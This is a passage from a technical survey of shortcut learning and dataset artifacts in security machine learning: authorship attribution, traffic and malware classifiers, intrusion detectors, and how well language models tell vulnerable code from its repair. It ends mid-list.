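Arp and colleagues tested authorship attribution, the task of identifying which programmer wrote a piece of code, on 1,632 programs from a Google competition in which 204 programmers had each solved the same eight problems. Competitors work against the clock, so most paste in a personal template of ready-made code, much of which the program never uses. The template identifies the author within this collection but reveals little about how that person writes code.

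When the researchers removed the unused code from the test programs, two leading attribution methods each fell in accuracy by 48%. When they also removed it from the training programs and retrained the classifiers, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level.

So the classifiers had relied heavily on the templates, although authors could be told apart almost as well by other features of their programs. Arp and colleagues found this encouraging because it suggests that the data may contain a genuine signal even when a model learns a shortcut. Training may have left that signal unused while an easier one was available. The Android results also suggest this. However, retraining can also lead a model to another artifact, so a recovered score does not prove that the model now uses a genuine signal.

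The drop on the test set is also imperfect evidence, because classifiers that have only seen programs with templates may do badly on programs without them partly because such inputs are unfamiliar. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, measured this problem in encrypted traffic classification, where a model has to identify the application or type of traffic without reading the encrypted content. They set the internet addresses to zero, first in the test data alone and then in the training data as well. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, in percent.

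| Model | Dataset | Original data | Zeroed in the test set | Zeroed in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |
| YaTC | USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba | USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |

For YaTC and NetMamba, Yu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the mismatch between training and test data. The recovery does not establish this, because a model can rely on a cue it doesn't need, as the authorship classifiers did. In a further test, the researchers replaced the addresses with different ones for each flow (the packets of one connection) instead of with zeros. These inputs should resemble the training data more closely, yet the scores fell almost as far, to 89.0 and 88.2, which suggests that both models did use the addresses to some extent.

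ET-BERT still scored 47 points below its original level after retraining. It may have lost information not available elsewhere in the data, or the zeros may have been a poor fit for what it learned in earlier training on other traffic. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

### Bytes that Windows ignores

Some features have no bearing on the task, so the effect of changing them is easier to interpret. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) studied MalConv, a convolutional network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues computed relevance with Integrated Gradients, using an empty file as the baseline because the network already gave a file of zeros a 20% chance of being malware.

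The headers, which describe how Windows should load the program, received more relevance than the code. Even the DOS header, a relic at the start of every Windows program, received some. Modern Windows reads only the two-byte marker at the beginning of this header and the pointer that starts at byte 60. The 58 bytes in between have no effect on what the program does.

Demetrio and colleagues altered only those bytes in 60 malicious programs, using the network's gradient to choose values that would lower the malware score. The network then classified 52 of the 60 as harmless, although the malware worked as before.

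This proves that irrelevant bytes can decide the network's answer. It does not show that they usually do, because the researchers chose the values to fool the network, and small changes chosen this way can fool many networks. Giving every file the same standard DOS header and counting how many classifications change would better measure how much the network ordinarily relies on the header. Demetrio and colleagues mention replacing the header this way as an easy way to undo the attack.

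They also conclude that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from a program's code and data sections. Their own relevance totals do not support this, because in those totals the code section has a large influence, though a smaller one than the headers.

### Copying the model as a small decision tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, combined explanations with interventions in a tool called Trustee. Instead of scoring the features behind one prediction, Trustee imitates the whole model with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. It works as follows, with the settings that the researchers suggest as a starting point:

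1. The model classifies its training examples, and its answers replace the original labels.
2. Trustee draws a random 30% of the examples, trains a tree on some of them and tests it on the others.
3. It adds the examples on which the tree and the model disagree to the pool again, with the model's answers, so that later trees are more likely to get them right.
4. After 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the closest agreement with the model. It then cuts this tree down to the ten branches that classify the most examples.
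5. It repeats the whole procedure ten times and returns the tree that agrees best with the others.

An expert then reads the tree, looks for suspicious questions and tests them by changing the data. Jacobs and colleagues applied this method to published systems whose code and data were available.

#### Virtual private networks

The first system was a convolutional network that distinguishes virtual private network (VPN) traffic from ordinary traffic by reading 784 bytes of each session. Its developers had reported precision and recall of about 100%. Trustee's tree reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test cases using only three bytes, numbers 43, 47 and 49.

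The cause was the format of the recordings. All the ordinary sessions included an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN sessions did not, so the same byte position held different information in the two classes. Byte 49 was a protocol number in most VPN sessions and part of a machine's hardware address in ordinary sessions.

To check this, the researchers changed the three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble ordinary traffic. If the network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified every VPN session. They then altered larger ranges of bytes.

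| Altered bytes | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes made no difference. The tree had matched the network on every test case but did not identify what the network needed. Many bytes differed between the two recording formats, so the network could still use the others when these three were changed. The later rows are good evidence that it depended on the start of each session, where the formats differ. Some of the fall in performance may have occurred because the changed inputs no longer looked like traffic of either kind.

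#### Heartbleed

The next model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It was trained to recognise attacks using CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used collection of artificially generated traffic. One of these attacks, Heartbleed, tricks a server into sending back more of its memory than it should. Trustee's tree identified all the Heartbleed examples with a single test on the size of the largest packet from the server, which is a sensible rule.

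But the recorded attacks also kept their connections open between messages. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool and packet sizes, but closed the connection after each successful response. The forest detected none of them. The tree's rule, based on packet size, should have detected them all, so the forest must also have relied on the long connections, which the tree did not show.

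#### Single bits of packet headers

The third model, nPrintML, received 4,480 features, one for each header bit in the first five packets of a flow. On CIC-IDS-2017 it had an F1 score of 0.999. Trustee's tree split mainly on the "time to live", a number that starts at a value that depends on the operating system and falls by one at each router a packet passes. The attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. The flooding attacks came from a Windows machine, while most other attacks came from Linux. As a result, the time to live nearly determined the label.

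The researchers removed these bits and retrained the model, then did the same with other prominent features until only the optional fields of one header remained. The F1 score was still 0.990. The new trees showed that the model was still separating attacks by single bits, although the high score would suggest a genuine signal by the reasoning applied to the authorship classifiers.

When Jacobs and colleagues tried the original model on about 4,000 flows from a university campus, its average recall over three classes was 0.315, about the same as guessing. It recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. It had identified port scans by the absence of a second packet, but most scans on the campus network had one. The test shows that a high score after deletion and retraining can depend on further artifacts, and that checking for this requires data from another source. It does not show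 which shortcut did the most harm, because the campus traffic differed from the training data in many ways.

Jacobs and colleagues stress that one such defect is enough reason to distrust a model, but that failing to find any does not prove the model sound. They also say that their cases are not representative of the field, because few published systems are reproducible enough to test.

### When a trivial model does as well

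Kitsune is a network intrusion detector made up of autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. It learns from normal traffic and raises an alarm when it reproduces new traffic badly. Arp and colleagues compared its detection of Mirai, a program that takes over household devices, with a rule that uses one number: the count of packets in a ten-second window. The rule takes the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃ of this count in normal traffic and treats a window as normal if

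Q₁ − 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁) ≤ packets ≤ Q₃ + 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁)

With false alarms on 0.1% of harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets. Kitsune, which computes 115 features for every packet, caught 88.2%.

As with VulDeePecker, the trivial model's success doesn't show how the complex model works. Trustee's tree had suggested that Kitsune relied on traffic volume, so Jacobs and colleagues tested this by spacing out some of the attack's packets without changing their order. Kitsune's anomaly scores then fell into the range of harmless traffic.

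Kitsune therefore did depend on traffic volume. It is still a poor example of a network that learned an artifact, because it was never trained on labelled attacks. The problem is mainly the test recording, in which the attack produces unusually heavy traffic. A flood of packets is also a real sign of some attacks, although a detector that needs one will miss an intruder who sends packets slowly.

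Yan, Lang and Li (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, found an even simpler rule for identifying the botnet traffic in CIC-IDS-2017. Searching for three successive packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes finds 88.6% of it, and 93.3% of the matches are correct. One lost packet would break the pattern. In another dataset, the recording software had marked harmless traffic "eth" and malicious traffic "sll", a difference that has nothing to do with the attacks.

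Yan and colleagues then tested whether a neural detector, LUCID, used such features. Its F1 score on one of their datasets fell from 94.9% to below 50% when they altered or removed the relative time, the protocol field and the TCP window size (how much data a receiver will accept).

### Traffic classifiers and the hosts they have seen before

*ProtoTab* (2026) cites similar findings for encrypted traffic. In recent reassessments, removing identifying fields and overlap between training and test data lowered the accuracy of representative models by more than 20 points.

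Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for the responsible fields without examining any model. Their tool, BiasSeeker, ranks packet fields by adjusted mutual information, which measures how much a field reveals about the label and corrects for chance. When half the examples are attacks and a cue agrees with the label in a share p of both classes, the mutual information in bits is

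I = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

For the two-cue detector, this gives 0.86 for the address and 0.53 for the behaviour. The ranking would be the same for a model that ignored the address, so it can only identify candidate shortcuts. Fields that matter only in combination, like the two bits in LaBonte and Muthukumar's task, need not have a value above zero, although Wang and colleagues argue that every shortcut must.

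The researchers ranked the fields in 19 datasets, then masked the suspected shortcuts in six of them and measured the accuracy of NetMamba and an ordinary decision tree. Setting addresses and ports to zero lowered accuracy on all six datasets, by 1.4 to 10.3 points for NetMamba and 0.8 to 10.9 for the tree. Masking other fields had less consistent effects. The paper also describes server names as a stable shortcut, but zeroing them raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets.

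Shortcuts may matter more in such data than these mostly modest losses suggest. Wang and colleagues split the flows at random, so traffic from the same devices could appear in both training and test data, and masking a few fields does not remove every trace of a device. When Yu and colleagues raised the share of source addresses common to both sets from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose by 33 points for a linear classifier and 32 for ET-BERT. With identifying fields masked, it rose by only about 8.

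They also tested models on connections started by devices that were absent from the training data. The table again shows macro-F1 in percent.

| Model | ISCXVPN, random split | ISCXVPN, new devices | USTC-TFC, random split | USTC-TFC, new devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50.2 | 18.9 | 97.8 | 74.1 |
| YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 | 98.7 | 75.4 |

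On new devices, the advanced models lost most of their lead over the linear classifier. Shortcuts may not explain all of this loss, since different devices may also use an application differently, which makes the task harder.

Yu and colleagues also compared importance rankings with the effect of deleting fields. On CSTNET-TLS 1.3, the source address was among the top five fields in 92% of rankings and the destination address in 67%. Removing the source address and retraining lowered performance by 22.4 points, but removing the destination address did not lower it. One likely reason is that other fields carried the same information. Someone who relied on the rankings would have treated both addresses as serious problems.

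#### Attacks on connected devices

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, deleted whole groups of features from a collection of 3.6 million flows between connected household and industrial devices. Apart from one type of attack, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine. Each type of attack also had its own recording period, so the time of a flow could reveal its label. Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on four sets of features and tested them on recordings not used in training. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, averaged over three splits.

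| Model | All features except timestamps | Without device identifiers | Behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 88.4 | 88.1 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Random forest | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.6 | 97.4 |
| Neural network | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.6 | 84.1 |
| Linear classifier | 89.9 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 90.6 |

Removing the device identifiers hardly changed the scores, although one machine had sent nearly all the attacks. Also removing ports and protocol details raised the scores by four points, which suggests that those features had misled the models on new recordings. But this is weak evidence, because there were only three splits and the standard deviations were six to eight points.

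The timestamps had a clearer effect. A tree can isolate the days of an attack by checking whether the time lies between two dates. A linear classifier can only treat later times as more or less suspicious, which does not help when attacks and harmless traffic alternate. Roy and Minu contrast the trees with the neural network, which got worse. But the network must have used the timestamps too, since ignoring them would have left its score unchanged, and the way it used them did not carry over to the new recordings. Its detection of denial-of-service attacks averaged 72.5% with a standard deviation of 47.6 points, which is consistent with two runs close to 100% and one near 18%.

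Average scores also hid a complete failure on one type of traffic. Some malware contacts its controller through a series of ordinary-looking requests for internet names. With all features except timestamps, three of the four models caught 27.8% of this traffic, and with only behavioural features none of them caught any. Roy and Minu conclude that the models had memorised the attacker's address. The comparison does not isolate the address, because the behavioural set also leaves out ports and protocol details. Detection rates with only the identifiers removed would show whether the conclusion is right.

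Unlike the authorship test, this test left no usable signal for detecting the attack. A single attack request looks like any other, and Roy and Minu suggest that a detector would have to examine many requests together.

### Whether deep networks are the problem

The classifiers that learned to tell app stores apart in the Android experiment were linear. The tendency claimed for deep networks in 2019 therefore also occurs in much simpler models. Using a linear model instead of a network would not have removed this artifact.

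The traffic studies allow a closer comparison, and they show no consistent difference between neural networks and simpler models. Zeroing addresses and ports lowered NetMamba's score by an average of 3.9 points over the six datasets and the decision tree's by 3.6. But zeroing sequence and acknowledgement numbers in one VPN dataset lowered NetMamba's score by 10.5 points and the tree's by only 1.4. On new devices, the linear classifier lost 62% of its ISCXVPN score, compared with 70% for YaTC and 67% for NetMamba. On USTC-TFC, all three lost about the same.

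The shortcuts a model can use depend on what it can compute. A linear classifier can give a large weight to a web address but, unlike a tree, cannot pick out separate weeks in a calendar. A deep network that reads raw bytes can use differences in format that no one would think to list as a feature. Networks therefore have more possible shortcuts, and they may also rely more on some of them, since the bias towards easily extracted cues grew with depth in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. None of the security studies isolates depth as the cause, because the models they compare also differ in their inputs and training.

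Shortcuts are easier to check in linear models than in neural networks. If a feature is either present or absent, removing it changes a linear model's score by exactly the feature's weight, whatever else the app contains. In a neural network, the effect can vary between inputs, and it can vanish when another feature carries the same information, as happened when Jacobs and colleagues altered three bytes of the VPN traffic.

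## Vulnerability detectors from word counts to language models

VulDeePecker had 1.2 million parameters. Researchers now use language models with thousands of times as many for the same task, so vulnerability detection is a good way to check whether larger models rely less on artifacts.

Vulnerability detectors have moved from word counts to language models, but their task has changed little. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on learned vulnerability detectors, published in leading software engineering and security venues from 2020 to 2024. In 88% of the papers, the detector had to judge a single function (a named block of code that other parts of a program call) without seeing the rest of the program.

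### Questions that a function alone cannot answer

Suppose a function divides by a number that its caller supplies. The program can crash if some caller supplies zero, but there is no flaw if every caller checks the number first. The function's text is the same in either case, so a detector that reads only the function must give the same answer for both.

To find out how common such cases are, Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking them. Only 151 of the 300 contained a flaw. Security fixes had changed many of the others for another reason, for example to pass an extra parameter that the repaired function now needed.

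All 151 real flaws depended on something outside the flawed function, usually the values its callers pass or the behaviour of another function. The researchers also tried to invent a plausible program in which each of 90 functions labelled secure would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82.

Detectors nevertheless score well on these datasets. To see how little information that takes, the researchers trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, only on how many times each word occurs in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares its F1 scores with those of leading models. The last column gives an estimated score for an ideal detector that flags every real flaw and nothing else, based on the share of correct labels in each sample.

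| Dataset | Word counts | Leading model | Correct "vulnerable" labels | Ideal detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 | 39% | 0.56 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 | 47% | 0.64 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 | 65% | 0.79 |

On BigVul, an ideal detector would have perfect precision but a recall of only 39%, because it would correctly leave the mislabelled functions unflagged. A model that scores 0.96 must therefore reproduce many wrong labels. Finding flaws cannot help it do that, so it must rely on artifacts of how the labels were assigned, such as signs that a security fix touched the function. Duplicate functions may also help, since Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set also appear in its training set.

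Missing context alone is weaker evidence that a detector relies on artifacts, because the available code can still make one answer more likely. A function that never checks its inputs is probably vulnerable more often than one that does, and a detector may legitimately use that. Devign's score of 0.68 could partly reflect such informed guesses. Missing context implies artifacts only when a score is higher than informed guessing could reach.

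Risse and colleagues call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the high scores, but acknowledge they did not prove that leading models use them. They show that BigVul and Devign can be largely solved with word counts, which ignore the order and structure of the code. The same method failed on DiverseVul, so that dataset may contain fewer cues of this kind.

### Comparing a flaw with its repair

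A paired test gives a model a vulnerable function and, separately, its repaired version. The two versions come from the same project and share most of their names, style and purpose, so a detector that relies on these cues will give both the same answer and get exactly one right.

Each pair has four possible outcomes. The model can flag only the vulnerable version (correct), only the repaired version (reversed), both, or neither. If C and R are the shares of correct and reversed pairs, the accuracy over all the functions is

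accuracy = ½ + ½ · (C − R)

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, built such a test, VulnPatchPairs, by pairing Devign's vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. They trained six language models for code in the usual way. The models' accuracy was 63% to 69% on Devign's own test, but 29% to 53% on VulnPatchPairs, with an average of 43%.

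An average below 50% is odd, because a model that ignored the repairs would score 50%. By the formula, CodeBERT's score of 29.4%, the lowest, means that reversed pairs outnumbered correct ones by 41% of all pairs, so it responded strongly to the repairs but in the wrong direction. Length is one possible reason, since repairs usually add code. If the vulnerable functions in the training data tend to be long, the model will be more likely to flag the repaired version.

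Labelling errors limit what the test can show. Ding and colleagues judged that only 36% of the functions labelled vulnerable in VulnPatchPairs were labelled correctly. If neither version has a flaw in the other 64% of pairs, an ideal detector would call both versions safe and be marked wrong on one, so its accuracy would be 68% instead of 100%. Risse and Böhme, who used a looser standard, found 68 correct labels in a sample of 100 from the source dataset.

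Risse and Böhme also edited test functions without changing what the code does. Renaming identifiers made little difference, but adding a second function and a call to it changed 18% of one model's answers from right to wrong. Across all the edits, accuracy on Devign fell by an average of 2.5 points. Training on functions with the same edit recovered 69% of this loss, while training on functions with a different edit increased the loss to 3.2 points. The models had learned to ignore the edit they were trained on, but not irrelevant code in general.

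Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset in 2024 with much better labels, 86% to 92% of which are correct. They removed duplicates, tested models on more recent code than they trained them on, and included only pairs that share at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2, a code model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68.3% on BigVul. On PrimeVul it scored 3.1%, or 18.1% after training on PrimeVul itself. Artifacts do not explain all of this drop, because fewer than 3% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable and F1 tends to fall when the target class is rarer.

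StarCoder2 labeled both versions as not vulnerable in 88.3% of the pairs and classified both correctly in 2.3%. GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, classified 12.9% of the pairs correctly when it reasoned step by step, compared with 22.7% for random guessing.

Paired tests have not become standard. *PatchCon* (2026), which trains a detector to separate vulnerable functions from their repaired versions, says that most detectors are still evaluated only with measures such as accuracy and F1.

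### The "Semantic Trap"

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined language models given further training in vulnerability detection. They looked for a failure they call the Semantic Trap, in which a model recognises code that resembles vulnerable code but does not recognise what makes code vulnerable.

The researchers built two datasets around the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. The paired set adds 19,418 repaired versions, and the unpaired set adds 19,418 unrelated functions. Any difference between results on the two sets should come from the non-vulnerable functions. The researchers trained five models with seven to eight billion parameters on each set, in two ways. Some models learned to give only the label, while others learned to write out their reasoning first. The reasoning models were trained on explanations from a more advanced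 language model that had been given the correct label and the developer's description of the code change.

The table gives the F1 scores in percent. The first number in each cell is for training on labels alone, and the second is for training with written reasoning.

| Model | Trained and tested on unpaired data | Trained on unpaired, tested on pairs | Trained and tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on unpaired |
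|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.7 / 67.4 | 72.7 / 60.9 | 66.1 / 54.3 | 65.9 / 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.9 / 68.1 | 72.9 / 61.2 | 66.4 / 56.9 | 67.5 / 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.7 / 70.7 | 72.5 / 63.7 | 68.0 / 59.8 | 67.1 / 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 78.2 / 54.8 | 72.4 / 52.7 | 65.5 / 52.7 | 65.9 / 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 82.1 / 63.6 | 72.7 / 58.8 | 58.9 / 55.6 | 61.9 / 55.6 |

Models trained on labels alone scored about 73% on the paired test, only about ten points lower than on unpaired data. But flagging every function would also score about 73%, because roughly 57% of the functions in the paired test are vulnerable. On average, the five models came close to flagging every function.

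| Training data | Test data | Reasoning | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | Unpaired | no | 83.4% | 24.7% | 58.7 |
| Unpaired | Unpaired | yes | 58.2% | 25.6% | 32.6 |
| Unpaired | Pairs | no | 97.3% | 94.6% | 2.7 |
| Unpaired | Pairs | yes | 60.4% | 55.8% | 4.5 |
| Pairs | Pairs | no | 70.5% | 61.0% | 9.5 |
| Pairs | Pairs | yes | 52.4% | 46.9% | 5.5 |
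| Pairs | Unpaired | no | 76.2% | 75.7% | 0.5 |
| Pairs | Unpaired | yes | 53.2% | 51.1% | 2.1 |

The third row is strong evidence of a shortcut. The models separated vulnerable functions from unrelated ones well, but they also flagged nearly all the repaired versions as vulnerable, so they had learned to recognise something that the repair did not remove.

Huang and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes models much more robust. It did cut false alarms on repaired code from 94.6% to 55.8%. But the models also caught far fewer flaws, 60.4% instead of 97.3%, so most of the change came from raising fewer alarms of any kind. The difference between the two rates rose by less than two points on average, and for Qwen2.5-Coder it did not rise at all. Among models trained on pairs, reasoning made the difference smaller. (The figures for DeepSeek-LLM with reasoning are almost identical for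 two different training sets, which may be a copying error.)

On the unpaired test, reasoning raised the share of flaws the models missed from 17% to 42% and left the number of false alarms about the same. A model that stops using a shortcut should score lower on an ordinary test, as the intrusion detector did when its builders deleted the addresses. But these results fit almost as well with the models simply having become worse at the task.

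In the last two rows of the table, models trained on pairs could barely tell vulnerable functions from unrelated ones. They may have learned to recognise repairs, for instance by an added check, and neither vulnerable nor unrelated functions contain such repairs.

The evidence that training with reasoning helps is stronger for edits that preserve the meaning of the code. Huang and colleagues renamed functions, inserted comments and added code that never runs. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models trained on labels alone, and mostly by no more than 1.1 points for those trained with reasoning. The reasoning models' stability on the unpaired data is some evidence of robustness, because they scored well above chance there. Stability on pairs is weaker evidence, because the scores of models close to chance have little room to fall.

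The third symptom, a weak one, was that models trained on labels alone did better when the repair had changed more of the text. Qwen3-8B's F1 score was 50.4% on the most similar pairs and 63.1% on the least similar. The correlations across individual pairs were tiny, between −0.03 and −0.07, and Huang and colleagues point out that small changes are harder for anyone to judge, including human experts. They found no reliable correlation for models trained with reasoning, though these models may have scored too low for one to appear.

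### How often a model raises an alarm

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (September 2026), Cichoń and Dmitruk object to how researchers score such tests. They mainly criticize F1 on single functions, but their objection also applies to the share of correct pairs.

They start from an imaginary model that does not read the code. It flags each function with a fixed probability p, independently of everything else. Its four outcomes are

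both flagged = p²
neither flagged = (1 − p)²
correct = reversed = p · (1 − p)

Half of the functions are vulnerable, so half of its alarms are correct. Its precision is ½ and its recall is p, which gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + 2p)

The F1 score therefore rises with the number of alarms, from 0.50 at p = 0.5 to 0.67 for a model that flags everything. The share of correct pairs instead peaks at 25% when p = 0.5 and falls to 9% at p = 0.9, although the model guesses at random in both cases. Only the difference between correct and reversed pairs, which Cichoń and Dmitruk call the net score, is zero for every p. It equals the difference in the last column of the previous table when the test includes the repaired version of every vulnerable function.

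They tested seven models through their developers' or hosts' interfaces and 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters. The table gives results on 1,000 pairs and includes two versions of the imaginary model for comparison. The last column gives the share of correct answers among the pairs where a model flagged exactly one member of the pair.

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Reversed | Net score | F1 | Right when answers differ |
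|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 | 0.661 | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 | 85% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.524 | 75% |
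| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 0.608 | 59% |
| Imaginary, p = 0.5 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 | 0.500 | 50% |
| Imaginary, p = 0.88 | 10.6% | 77.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 0 | 0.638 | 50% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 score mainly because it flags 88% of all functions. It gets almost the same share of pairs right as a hypothetical model that flags functions at random at the same rate. But the random model reverses 10.6% of pairs and GPT-5.2 only 1.9%, so GPT-5.2 does respond to some repairs, usually in the right direction.

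Across seven models and six collections of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with the share of correct pairs. Other choices mattered less. Using a language model to extract the verdict from the full answer, instead of taking it from a fixed line, typically changed the share of correct pairs by 0.1 points. Letting GPT-5.2 reason at greater length raised that share by about two points, which could be chance.

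For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The imaginary model still does not describe them well, because it treats the two versions independently. In 64 of the 68 models, the answers for the two versions matched more often than independent answers would. These models' answers depend on the code, but mostly on the part that the repair doesn't change.

### What the objection changes

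The objection strengthens the case against ordinary scores. A high F1 score on balanced data may reflect little more than a tendency to flag functions as vulnerable, so it cannot show that a model detects flaws. The objection also doesn't undermine the main finding about the Semantic Trap. A model that flags 97% of vulnerable functions and 95% of repaired ones has a high alarm rate, but the gap between the two figures does not depend on that rate alone, and it is only two percentage points.

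GPT-4 in 2024 had a weak ability to recognise repairs, which a comparison with random guessing conceals. It got fewer pairs right than random guessing would because it usually gave both versions the same answer. Among the 564 pairs, it got 73 right and reversed 47. A model that could not tell the versions apart would produce a difference that large only about one time in fifty.

The benefit of written reasoning becomes doubtful, because much of it looks like a lower alarm rate.

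Larger models in the Qwen3 family suffer less from this problem, but size is a poor guide across developers. The family's net score rises from 3.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 9.6 at 4 billion, 12.2 at 8 billion and 14.1 at 14 billion. The newer Qwen3.6-27B reaches 20.5, close to Grok 4.3. But the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 2.6, and seven models trained specially for security score between −3 and 4.

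The last column of the table is more favourable to the stronger models. When Claude Opus 4.8 gave the two versions different answers, it was right nine times out of ten, compared with 65% for Qwen3-8B and 61% for GPT-4 in the older test. The comparison is imperfect, since a model that rarely distinguishes the versions may do so only in easy cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since released newer models.

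A model that gives both versions the same answer is not necessarily using a shortcut. If a repair adds a check on an input, the original may be safe or unsafe depending on its callers, so a careful expert who saw only the function might flag both versions or neither. Nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs, so it is unclear how much missing context contributes to the low scores. An expert should still rarely flag only the repaired version, and the strongest models rarely make that mistake.

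Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested whether the models encode information that their verdicts don't reflect. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activations to rank the vulnerable version of a pair above the repaired one. Its median accuracy was 78% on pairs of nearly equal length. The verdicts of six models, scored as rankings on the full set of pairs, were right 50% to 57% of the time. The models resemble the image networks that encoded a genuine cue but dropped it in the final layer.

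The probe may itself depend on an artifact. The repaired version is longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so always labelling the shorter version vulnerable would beat the probe without reading any code. Comparing pairs of equal length removes that advantage, but on the 125 pairs where the repair had removed code, the probe's median accuracy was only 55%. It seems to detect added code rather than flaws. Paired tests remove the cues that both versions share, but the way people write repairs introduces new ones.

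### Findings confirmed by running the program

All of these tests compare a model's answer with a label, so a model can score well by using anything that predicts the label. Risse and colleagues suggest asking for stronger evidence, a test case that demonstrates the flaw in the actual program. Someone can then run the program on that input and see whether it fails.

An artifact can still influence where a model looks. The model might search functions with long names first because they were often vulnerable in its training data. If it finds nothing, it has wasted effort. But a function's name does not make a program fail, so if the search produces a working test case, the flaw is real whatever prompted the search. A model with no knowledge of security can guess yes-or-no labels correctly half the time on balanced data, but an arbitrary input will seldom reveal a specific memory error.

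Running the program also solves the problem of context, because the callers, other functions and data type definitions missing from the isolated function are all present. Some of the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used were labeled this way, from flaws that researchers had reproduced by running the software, rather than by assuming that every function changed in a security fix was vulnerable. The models still received only single functions, so they lacked this context despite the better labels.

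Models that can read and run a whole project face a different task, which the scores in this section do not measure. Even on single functions, a change in a model's approach can make a large difference. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a 2026 system in which several agents first work out how the code is supposed to behave. It got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right, about three times the best result they list for a single model on any of the published sets of pairs.

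A confirmed finding proves that a flaw is present, but a failure to find one does not prove that a program is safe, as Risse and colleagues note. A list of confirmed flaws also does not show how many the model missed, so a shortcut that makes it overlook unfamiliar kinds of code could go unnoticed. When a program fails during the check, the cause may be the test setup, or the use of a function in a way the real program never uses it. A model may also recall a flaw published before its training. The findings hardest to explain by dataset artifacts are flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about and then confirmed and repaired.

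## Whether explanations find artifacts nobody suspected

Most of the tests described so far start from a suspicion, such as a guess that a detector relies on addresses. Explanations would be most useful if they could reveal artifacts nobody suspected. For that to happen, the artifact has to show up in the relevance scores, and someone who isn't looking for it has to notice it among thousands of explanations.

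### Choosing which explanations to read

The data for Drebin+ alone contain 129,013 apps, far too many for anyone to read an explanation of each. Warnecke's thesis proposes a scheme called PROF for choosing a few. It treats each explanation as a point in space, with one coordinate per feature, and works in three steps:

1. PROF scores every explanation r by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, γ(r) = (1/k) · Σₗ ‖r − ηₗ‖, where η₁ to ηₖ are the neighbours. A low score means that many similar explanations exist.
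2. It drops the middle of the score distribution. With the setting Warnecke used, 90% of the explanations disappear. Those left with low scores are prototypes, and those with high scores are outliers.
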